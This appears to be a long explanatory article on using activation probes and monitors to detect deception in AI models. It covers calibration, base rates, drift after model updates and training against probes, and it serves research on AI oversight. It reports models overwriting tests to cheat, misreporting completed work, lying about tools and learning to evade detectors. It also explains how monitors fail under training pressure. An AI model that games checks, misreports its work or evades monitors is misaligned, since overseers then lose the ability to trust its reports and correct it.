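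The separate tenth contained only 58 harmless transcripts, so an individual threshold's false-positive rate could be far from the target. In the single split that Pramod and colleagues report in detail, one threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless transcripts flagged 13%. Another flagged only 1.3%, and its monitor caught 54% of attacks when it could have caught 86% within the budget.

Tied scores caused a further problem. These monitors rate transcripts from 1 to 10, and many harmless transcripts received the same high rating. A threshold must flag all of them or none, so most of the main monitors had no usable threshold for a budget of 2%, however much data the researchers had. An activation probe rarely has this problem because its scores are continuous, but a trigger based on a language model's ratings or a count of suspicious words could easily have it.

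The calibration and test cases also have to come from different tasks or requests. In a dataset of refused requests that Gao used, 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set, and 52 of those were among the cases he had used for calibration. His results held up when he removed the overlap. Splitting the data by task or request, rather than by transcript, prevents this problem.

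### Three reasons a good probe can give a bad alarm

Gao applied the whole procedure to four prediction tasks, none of them about deception, and examined three possible failures separately. He compared a monitor on the visible text, a probe on activations, and a combination of both. He decided before looking at the results at each threshold that a monitor had to catch at least 80% of positive cases within budgets of 5% and 10%. No alarm met all his conditions on any of the four tasks.

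A probe can have too few honest cases to set an alarm threshold. One probe predicted whether an agent would fail at tasks in a customer-management program, with an AUROC of 0.874. Its calibration data contained only 23 independent task templates, and even a 10% false-positive budget requires 29. The rule therefore set no threshold and the probe raised no alarms, which a careless report could have presented as a false-positive rate of zero.

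**No threshold within the budget catches enough.** For recognising high-stakes requests, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them with a 5% budget and 74% with a 10% budget. Having little calibration data probably explains part of the shortfall, since there were only 69 cases and the threshold turned out to flag just 0.7% of ordinary requests. For predicting refusals, the combined monitor had 372 calibration cases but still caught only 72% and 78% at the same budgets, and setting aside more data for calibration didn't solve the problem. More honest cases can't help if many of the cases a developer wants to catch score no higher than the highest-scoring honest ones.

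The probes were still useful in these two tasks. With the 5% budget, adding activations to the text-based monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests it caught from 38% to 64%. Gao objects to treating a high AUROC as proof that an alarm will work. In an exploratory test, he optimized the refusal probe only for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught with the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection worse, so the method doesn't reliably improve detection.

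**The calibration cases don't match the cases in use.** The third test used AgentDojo, in which an agent reads a tool's output containing a malicious instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will obey. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% limit on false positives, the rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which should have kept the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. The probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of a rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%.

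The model, the probe and the threshold stayed the same, and all the cases came from one benchmark. Only the users' tasks differed. Moving a probe from internal testing to public use is a much larger change.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch in a text-similarity guardrail. Its threshold produced no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. If those replies had been independent and representative, the formula above would put the false-positive rate below about 1.6%. When the templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also reduced the real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

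Gao's results are limited evidence about deception probes. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, two short of the minimum he set beforehand, and used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao doesn't claim that activation monitors generally fail. His most useful suggestion for a response trigger is that developers report the three problems separately, because each needs a different remedy: more honest cases, a better probe, or a calibration sample closer to real use.

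### A score is not a probability

The methods above use only the order of the scores. If a developer doubles every value of w·h + b before applying the sigmoid function, a value of 2.5 becomes 5, and the probe's output rises from 0.92 to 0.993, which looks like near certainty. But the ranking of cases stays the same, so the AUROC does too, and so do the alarms once the developer moves the threshold to match.

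If scores are calibrated probabilities, about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are deceptive. Checking this requires labelled examples of both deceptive and honest cases, in the proportions found in real use. Developers rarely have such data.

Cundy and Gleave set their detector's threshold at 0.999 to catch about 80% of deceptive responses. A response that scored 0.99 raised no alarm, although a reader who took the score as a probability would think it almost certainly deceptive. An alarm report should therefore avoid presenting the score as a percentage chance of lying.

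### When a model changes

A probe relies on directions in one model's activations, and changing the model can shift those directions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that only seem unsafe. Duan then updated the models and reused the probes unchanged, testing 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

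Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, depending on the method. When Duan fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, the AUROC fell by at least that much in 43–54% of cases. In about 14% it ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% of the tests on seemingly unsafe requests.

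A small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger fall in detection at strict thresholds. For the probe that detects high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

The information was usually still in the model. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He also found a repair that needs no labels, in which the developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. In a targeted set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method succeeded on all of them.

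None of Duan's probes detected deception, and the larger of his two models had 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on those percentages, is to recheck the probe after any fine-tuning and to do at least a quick check after quantization. The developer should also recheck the threshold after changing the probe's layer, the way token scores are combined, the system prompt or the agent's tools, because each change can shift the scores of honest runs even when the weights stay the same.

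Repairing the probe doesn't by itself restore the old false-positive rate. Duan's standard concerns the order of the scores, and a mapping that restores that order may still shift all the scores up or down. If the false-positive limit is 1%, the developer therefore has to score at least 299 independent honest runs from the updated model before relying on the probe's alarms again.

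## What does an alarm mean when deception is rare?

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if nearly all the responses it scores are honest. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses and flags 1% of the honest ones. That is better than the probe Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on denials of a hidden goal, which caught 94% and had a 3% false positive rate. The hypothetical probe raises 95 true alarms, plus 9,999 false ones from the 999,900 honest responses. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are true, so an investigator would have to read about 106 flagged responses for each deceptive one.

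Bayes' rule gives the answer for any other set of numbers. In its odds form, the rule is

odds of deception after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Before the alarm, the odds of deception are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105, after the alarm. A likelihood ratio of 95 is strong evidence by most standards, but the alarm is still probably false because deception was so unlikely to begin with. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the ratio would have to be about 10,000, which means a probe that catches 95% of deception could flag no more than about one in 10,500 honest responses.

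### Adding a second check

The odds form makes it easy to add more evidence. Suppose a second check catches 80% of deceptive responses and flags 5% of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 16. The developer runs it only on the 10,094 responses that the probe has flagged. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it also flags 76 of the 95 true alarms and about 500 of the 9,999 false ones. That leaves about 576 transcripts, a manageable number to read, and about 13% of them are deceptive.

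A third check of the same quality, again with independent errors, would leave 61 true alarms and 25 false ones. That would make 71% of the alarms true, but the system would miss 39 of the 100 deceptive responses. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that flag people who match a minimum number of suspicious attributes. A higher minimum quickly reduces matches among innocent people, but beyond a certain point it also misses the real targets.

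The developer could instead act when either the probe or the second check raises an alarm. If both ran on all million responses, this would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also raise about 59,500 false alarms.

All these figures assume that the two checks' false alarms are independent, so the second check flags 5% of the probe's false alarms, just as it flags 5% of honest responses in general. But a short story about a con artist may both raise a probe's score and lead a language model reading the transcript to flag it. Two probes trained on similar data are even more likely to share mistakes, because both may have learned to recognise role-play or an instruction to lie. The table shows how the example changes as more false alarms overlap, with 76 true alarms in every row.

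| Share of the probe's false alarms that the second check also flags | False alarms left | Share of remaining alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 500 | 13% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.75% |

The second check could have an overall false-positive rate of 5% in every row. At that rate, it wrongly flags nearly 50,000 of the million responses, enough to include every false alarm from the probe. So its published error rate gives no information about how many false alarms the two share. Overlap matters much less for the true alarms, because the second check catches 80 deceptive responses and the probe misses only five, so both catch between 75 and 80.

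Gao gives a formal reason not to treat a probe and a text monitor as separate sources of evidence. Once a model's weights are fixed, the text it processes determines its activations, so a reader who had all of that text and knew the model perfectly could do at least as well as any probe. Real readers fall far short of this and may not have all the text, so a probe can still add something in practice. The monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared with their probes were not given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt.

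A developer can measure the overlap by running both checks on honest cases from the product and counting how many both flag. If the errors were independent, both checks would flag 1% × 5% = 0.05% of cases. A measured rate of 0.5% would be ten times that, which corresponds to the 50% row. A simpler option is to treat "both checks flag the response" as a single alarm and calibrate that. By the sample-size rule for thresholds, about 6,000 independent honest cases with no joint alarm would show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is at most 0.05%.

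*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) concludes that requiring two monitors to agree helps when they raise false alarms on different cases. Its test combined a sparse-autoencoder monitor with a hand-written grammatical rule on a toy language task, and the combination had no false positives. But the rule alone had none by design, so the result doesn't show how well two fallible monitors would work together.

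The best second check uses different evidence from the probe. In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning an inbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A script that compares such reports with the record of deletions would catch this. The script can also be wrong, for instance when a log entry is missing, but that has little to do with whatever makes a probe misfire.

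### Triggering on the number of alarms

If most individual alarms are false, a developer could respond to the total number of alarms instead. With no deception, the probe would raise about 10,000 alarms per million responses. If false alarms are independent, the standard deviation of that total is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. If 1,000 of the million responses are deceptive, the expected total rises to 10,940, more than nine standard deviations above normal, even though nobody can tell which alarms are true.

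The original 100 deceptive responses would raise the total only to 10,094, which is well within chance variation. But at the same rate of deception, ten million responses would produce 940 extra alarms, compared with a standard deviation of about 315. Counting alarms can therefore reveal rarer deception as the number of responses grows.

This only works if the false-positive rate stays the same. A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% adds about 1,000 false alarms per million responses, slightly more than 1,000 deceptive responses would add. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the extra false alarms grow in proportion to the traffic. The mismatch in Gao's agent test was much larger, with false alarms at nearly twice the intended rate.

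Chance variation can also be larger than the formula gives. If false alarms arrive in groups of 25 because one customer's script sends many similar requests, the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 500.

Rates of real misbehaviour also change over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts during deployment may partly explain this.

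To find out why the number of alarms has risen, the developer needs comparisons that change only one thing. The developer can replay the same recent prompts through an earlier model, with the probe and threshold set for that model. The developer can also take a sample of the prompts and remove whatever gives the model a reason to deceive, while keeping the task the same, as in the paired tasks of Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce, compared with earlier measurements of the same kind.

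| Explanation | New model, real prompts | Earlier model, same prompts | New model, control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests have changed in a way that raises scores | more alarms | more alarms | more alarms |
| The new model's honest responses score higher | more alarms | no change | more alarms |
| The new model deceives more when it has a reason to | more alarms | no change | no change |

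The patterns are not proof, because a model that deceives without any visible incentive would match the second row, and a model whose honest responses score higher under pressure would match the third. A threatening email, for example, might affect a model's activations without making it lie. The comparison also needs a large sample. Distinguishing 1.0% from 1.1% by three standard errors takes nearly 190,000 independent responses in each group.

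The old and new models should run in the same replay system. When Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. Comparing a replay of the old model with live results from the new one could therefore show an increase that didn't happen.

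Once a count has risen, checking a random sample of alarms may settle the question faster. If 1,000 responses per million are deceptive, 8.7% of the alarms are true, and a random sample of 50 alarms has about a 1% chance of including no true ones. A small team can check 50 alarms in a few days if it can use logs or reruns to establish which reports were false.

### The same problem with people

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, works through this arithmetic for lie detectors used on government employees. Its example is a workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. The test has an accuracy index (equivalent to AUROC) of 0.90, which the Council considered better than polygraphs could be expected to achieve in practice.

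With a threshold that catches 80% of spies, 8 of the 10 spies fail the test, along with 1,598 loyal employees. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the spies pass. The Council concluded that polygraph results were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees.

If the same test is used in a criminal investigation where half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. Improving the test makes less difference than using it on a group in which more people are deceptive. An appendix from the National Academies Press gives the number of false positives per true positive when the test catches half of the deceptive people. If one person in 1,000 is deceptive, improving the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces that number from 545 to 70. With the index held at 0.80, raising the share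 of deceptive people from one in 1,000 to one in two reduces it from 232 to 0.23.

The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they use polygraphs at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years.

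The Council also warned that asking examiners to agree can make a test look more reliable without making it more accurate. If each examiner sees the previous verdicts, they will disagree less, but their combined judgement will probably be worse. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that a probe scored a transcript 0.99 is no longer an independent check on the alarm, so it would be better to mix flagged transcripts with unflagged ones and hide the scores.

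Some differences between probes and polygraphs favour probes. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests because a more accurate test usually follows, but the Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Developers of AI agents often have one, since they can check an agent's claims against logs and rerun the same task a hundred times, which nobody can do with an employee.

### How rare is deception in practice?

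Benchmarks are a poor guide to the base rate because their tasks are selected for situations where models are likely to deceive. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests seven models on software engineering tasks, reports overall deception rates of 50% on its "active" tasks and 64% on its "passive" ones. The rates also differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 3% of active tasks and no passive ones.

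Williams and colleagues found that in real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 turns and misrepresented completed work in about 259. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in only 65 of every 100,000, so a base rate measured on one model may be badly out of date for the next.

These rates come from a language model that graded each response with access to the original model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may make mistakes. Because lies are rare, wrongly flagging even 0.1% of honest turns would account for about 100 of the 207 apparent lies per 100,000 turns. The data also exclude business customers, the API and the coding product Codex, where many agents work.

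Most of this misreporting probably isn't scheming. The rate of scheming is unknown and may be too low to measure with ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same project, says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Because the base rate is so uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting the share of alarms that are true for a range of plausible base rates. The table does this for the two checks in the example, assuming that their error rates don't change with the base rate and that their errors are independent.

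| Base rate | True alarms, probe alone | True alarms, both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in some benchmarks | 99% | 99.9% |
| 207 in 100,000, GPT-5.4 lying about tools | 16% | 76% |
| 100 in a million, the example | 0.9% | 13% |
| 1 in 200,000, the limit of OpenAI's method | 0.05% | 0.8% |

The same two checks therefore work quite well for finding ordinary lies about tools but are nearly useless for identifying a single case of something much rarer.

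### Targeted audits

A developer can also raise the base rate by choosing which responses to examine. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. In the running example, suppose 20,000 of the million responses report an irreversible action, and these include 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. If the probe runs only on these responses, it raises 76 true alarms and 199 false ones, so 28% of its alarms are true. This is better than adding the second check, although the other 20 deceptive responses go unexamined.

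Testing only a selected group makes a positive result more credible if deception is more common in that group, but not otherwise. A commission on FBI security recommended polygraphs only for staff who could do the most damage, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but doesn't make any given positive result more likely to be true. Similarly, restricting a probe to an agent's most dangerous actions saves work, but doesn't make an alarm more credible unless agents lie about those actions more often than about others.

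An audit can also create situations in which deception is likely. Zhang and colleagues found deception in about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisively judged runs under pressure. At that base rate, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 95 would be true 97% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 1.7%, it would be true about 63% of the time. The likelihood ratio would have to be measured again on these tasks, because pressure may also raise the scores of honest reports. Finding out how often a model deceives real users still requires mass monitoring, because these audits only test it under pressure.

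However, models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99–100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use and about 5% of replayed conversations. A scheming model that behaves well during tests would therefore be more likely to reveal itself in replays of real tasks, but deception is rare there, so false alarms are a problem again.

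### What a quiet probe shows

The absence of an alarm also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of deceptive responses that the probe misses divided by the share of honest responses that it passes. In the example this is 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05, so the absence of an alarm makes the odds of deception about 20 times lower. Only 5 of the 989,906 responses without an alarm are deceptive. But a response picked at random already had a 99.99% chance of being honest, so most of the confidence that a response without an alarm is honest comes from the base rate.

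The factor of 20 also depends on the probe catching 95% of deception. If it catches only 19% at the same false-positive rate, close to what Zhang and colleagues measured at their strictest threshold, the absence of an alarm reduces the odds of deception by less than a fifth. If it catches 1%, the same as the false-positive rate, the absence of an alarm is no evidence either way. When lies tend to score below honest answers, as in some of the tests by Moustafa and colleagues, getting no alarm can even be slight evidence of deception. A developer can estimate the false-positive rate from ordinary traffic, but nobody has been able to measure the detection rate for scheming.

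A probe that misses one kind of lie will probably miss it every time, so repeated quiet results are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. If misses were independent, two quiet results would reduce the odds of deception by a factor of 400, and three by a factor of 8,000. But suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and a 50% chance that the probe can detect its kind of scheming. Even if a probe that can detect it would be certain to raise an alarm during a long audit, a quiet audit lowers the chance of scheming only to about 5%. Running the same probe for another year wouldn't lower it further, but a different method might, if it can detect the kinds of scheming that the probe misses.

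The National Research Council found the same mistake in several federal agencies, where officials widely believed that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for 15 years, and the council judged that three polygraph tests during that time would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. It advised agencies not to relax other security measures when employees pass. For a developer, that means continuing to check logs and limit what an AI agent can do, however long the probe has gone without raising an alarm.

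## What happens to a probe when models are trained against it?

A developer measures a probe's error rates on one version of a model, and even ordinary updates to that model can change them. The risk is greater when the probe's scores influence training, because training may then lower the scores without making the model more honest.

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe flags its response. The model can avoid the penalty by being honest, or by deceiving in a way the probe doesn't flag. If people also prefer some unnoticed lies to the truth, such as a report that a failed task succeeded, then a lie that the probe misses earns the highest reward. The model doesn't have to know that the probe exists, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, avoid the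 common term "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal, and training can produce evasion in a model that has no plan to deceive anyone.

Researchers have shown that deliberate optimisation against a probe can defeat it. Developers would benefit more from knowing whether a given kind of training leads to honesty or evasion.

### A lie detector in the labelling process

Some people who label training data can recognise a lie, but their time is expensive. Cheaper labellers miss lies and tend to prefer responses that contain them. A company might therefore use a lie detector, sending the flagged responses to the experts and leaving the rest to the cheaper labellers. Cundy and Gleave simulated this arrangement in four steps.

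1. The researchers trained a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using true labels for 5% of DolusChat, their dataset of paired truthful and deceptive replies.
2. They used the probe to help label the remaining examples. A lie that it missed had a reward of +2, a truthful reply 1, and a lie that it caught −1.
3. They trained the model on the resulting preferences, using one of two methods.
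4. They asked the trained model new questions, and GPT-4o judged whether its replies were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

The rewards determined how often the simulated labellers chose each reply. If two replies have rewards R₁ and R₂, the labeller prefers the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, a detected lie beats the truth 12% of the time, although the figure in the paper is 5%.

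The first training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is off-policy, so the model learns from the fixed pairs of replies and writes none of its own during training. The second, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is on-policy. The model writes several replies to each question, a reward model trained on the same preferences scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The model can therefore find rewarding replies that the dataset doesn't contain.

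With on-policy training, the outcome changed abruptly with the detector's sensitivity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of the lies during labelling, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. Lies made up 93% of the replies in one run where the detector had caught 57% of the lies during labelling, but only 8% in another where it had caught 95%. Off-policy training kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector became weaker.

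A simple calculation shows why the on-policy result is worrying. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Lying earns more than the reward of 1 for honesty only if t is below one third. At 57%, the detection rate for lies in the dataset, the average lie earns about 0.29. But on-policy training favours the lies that earn the most, which are those the detector misses, so the 57% rate no longer applied to the model's own lies. Cundy and Gleave found that the deceptive models almost always got past the detector used in their training.

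The other important condition was a penalty for departing from an honest reference model. On-policy training maximised

R − β × D,

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception approached zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. A strong penalty can therefore partly make up for a weak detector, provided that the reference model is honest to begin with. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such penalties are practical at the frontier, because developers now train reasoning models with ever lower values of β.

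They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong penalty for departing from an honest model, and a separate monitor never used in training. Catching that many lies requires a low threshold, which also sends more honest replies to the expensive reviewers. A company that raises the threshold to save money on reviews could end up teaching its model to deceive.

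Two details make the result less bleak. Many of the deceptive model's replies scored below the alarm threshold but well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. And all the experiments started from chat models that already had some training in honesty, and used a single dataset in which every question gives the model something to lie about. However, a more accurate reward model led to more deception at the same detection rate, because it was better at learning which lies went undetected.

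The detector always used the original model's activations, even when it scored replies written by the trained model. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce text that evades a detector based on an unchanged model. It does not show whether training also changes a model's own activations so that a probe stops working on them.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, examined both possibilities on a task where cheating arises without prompting. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems, but left a loophole that let it overwrite the tests for its code. On the standard set of problems, the model learned to cheat in every run without a monitor. This cheating is narrower than strategic deception, but it resembles the false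 reports of completed work that a developer might want a trigger to catch.

The researchers then penalized the models whenever a probe's score passed a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. In most runs, the models still learned to cheat, and the models ended up slightly worse at solving problems honestly than before training.

The probe's accuracy before training had been a poor predictor of this. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that had access to the correct labels but made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model could not make its cheating any harder to detect. A real probe's mistakes follow a pattern, so training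 can favour the kinds of cheating it misses. A developer who plans to train with a probe therefore needs to know which cases it gets wrong as well as how many.

Wong and colleagues distinguished two outcomes that a developer cannot tell apart from the probe's alarms alone. In one, the model cheats in ways that the probe would have missed even before training. In the other, the model's activations have changed, so the probe gives the same text a lower score than it would on the original model. A developer can tell which has happened by running the trained model's responses through the original model and comparing the probe's scores. In these experiments, the model first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and its activations changed only after cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues present this change, which occurred under an ordinary penalty, as contrary to *The Obfuscation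 Atlas* (2026), an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues that found training against a monitor could produce either honesty or evasion.

Light or infrequent penalties didn't prevent cheating. Heavier ones prevented it more often, but the probe's scores also drifted further, and in 40% of runs with the heaviest penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. When the researchers discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them, the scores didn't drift, although models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Making the problems easier also reduced cheating. On the easiest set, models learned to cheat in only 60% of unmonitored runs, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often.

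The researchers trained a probe on examples of this exact form of cheating, taken from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, it prevented cheating and its scores didn't drift. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but there its scores averaged 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it would have given the same text on the original model. A developer looking at one of these runs would have seen good behavior and low probe scores, with no sign that the probe had become much less sensitive.

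### Goodfire's probe-based rewards

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, argues that developers should use internal signals to shape what a model learns. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as rewards to reduce a model's hallucinations. Goodfire's summary post, also titled *Features as Rewards*, reports that the probe remained usable as a monitor afterwards. According to the notes to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire researchers, the key was to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could then change its score only by writing different text, and the team hoped that honesty would be easier to learn than evasion.

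In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire applied the approach to cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, and they instructed the model not to open a file that contained the target. Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

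The researchers then subtracted from the reward a score based on the model's activations. Cheating nearly vanished within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. A score based on a random direction did not have this effect, so the benefit came from what the chosen direction detected. Removing every attempt that opened the file, which doesn't require a probe, worked in only one of three runs.

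The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles that weren't used in training, where a forbidden file contained the best move. The model trained without a probe opened that file in 99% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model and at most 0.4% for the models trained with internal scores.

The effect on the probe depended largely on whether training could act on its score directly. Training uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in each of the model's weights would change some quantity. If gradients pass through the probe's score, training adjusts the weights to lower the score of a given text. If they don't, the score only influences which responses training reinforces. The table shows how well probes could detect the unwanted behaviour after each kind of training. The second row comes from a separate experiment that trained two models to stop giving harmful answers.

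| Behaviour and models | Original probe before training | Original probe, gradients through its score | Original probe, score used only as a reward | New linear probe after training with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file, Qwen3.5-9B (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

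When the model was trained with gradients through the probe's score, the original probe did little better than guessing, but a new linear probe could still find the information in the activations. When the researchers continued the Mistral run for 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, worse than guessing, while new probes still scored 0.83 or higher. The experiments on harmful answers used one run per setting, so small differences between settings mean little.

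Fel and colleagues also reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters by penalising their reliance on an internal direction for it. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the cases perfectly.

A new probe needs fresh labelled examples and, as after any model update, a new threshold before it can restore a response trigger. In the arithmetic game, Fel and colleagues tested the probes by running the original model's transcripts through the trained model. This shows that the trained model still represents the old form of cheating in a way that probes can read, but not whether the probe would catch a new form that appeared during training.

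A model can also get a low score without being useful. After longer training against a score from a frozen copy, some answers turned into long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. Even the best checkpoints refused 14–20% of safe requests in a test of over-caution, compared with 2–10% for models trained with gradients through the probe.

The models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems according to Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel told Booth that Goodfire is betting that larger models will represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes easier to build. The company rents its tools to other AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in that bet. Monitoring at frontier scale is still an open question, according to the paper.

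### Drift without a penalty

Duan's fine-tuning tests showed that a probe can lose accuracy even when the model isn't trained against it, but training doesn't always have this effect. In Fel and colleagues' experiment on harmful answers, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.87 on a version of the model trained without any penalty for harm.

If a probe weakens, the developer therefore can't conclude that the penalty caused it. A fair test compares the model with a second copy that had the same training without the penalty. If the original probe does equally badly on both copies, the cause is ordinary drift. The fall from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the arithmetic game could be partly drift.

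Ordinary drift requires maintenance, such as resetting the threshold or refitting the probe. If the probe's readings fall only in the copy trained against it, refitting may restore them for now, but continuing the same training could degrade the refitted probe too.

### Selecting for silence

A probe can influence a model even when the probe's score isn't part of the reward. Cundy and Gleave point out that showing human labellers a "deception alarm" is equivalent to their experiment, because the labellers' choices pass the probe's judgements on to the model. People who add such an alarm may not think of it as training against a probe.

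Retraining until the alarms stop has a similar effect to training against the probe. Suppose an audit with a probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A developer trains a model, audits it, and starts a new training run if the audit flags it. How much to trust the first model that passes depends on how often the training process produces deceptive models.

| Share of training runs that produce a deceptive model | Share of runs flagged | Chance that a model which passes is deceptive |
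|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 49% |

The developer doesn't know which row applies, but the failed audits are evidence for the second. Five alarms in a row have about a 36% chance in the second row and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance in the first. If the two rows seemed equally plausible at the start, a sixth model that passes is about as likely to be deceptive as honest. Someone who sees only the sixth audit might think the chance of deception was close to 1%, so a report of the final result has to include the number of failed attempts.

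This example assumes that each new run is independent and that the audit remains equally good at catching deception. If the developer instead changes the data or rewards after each alarm and keeps the changes that make the probe fire less often, the probe may work less well on later models. Fel and colleagues list such adjustments, made after developers notice cheating, among the pressures on monitoring that already exist in ordinary training.

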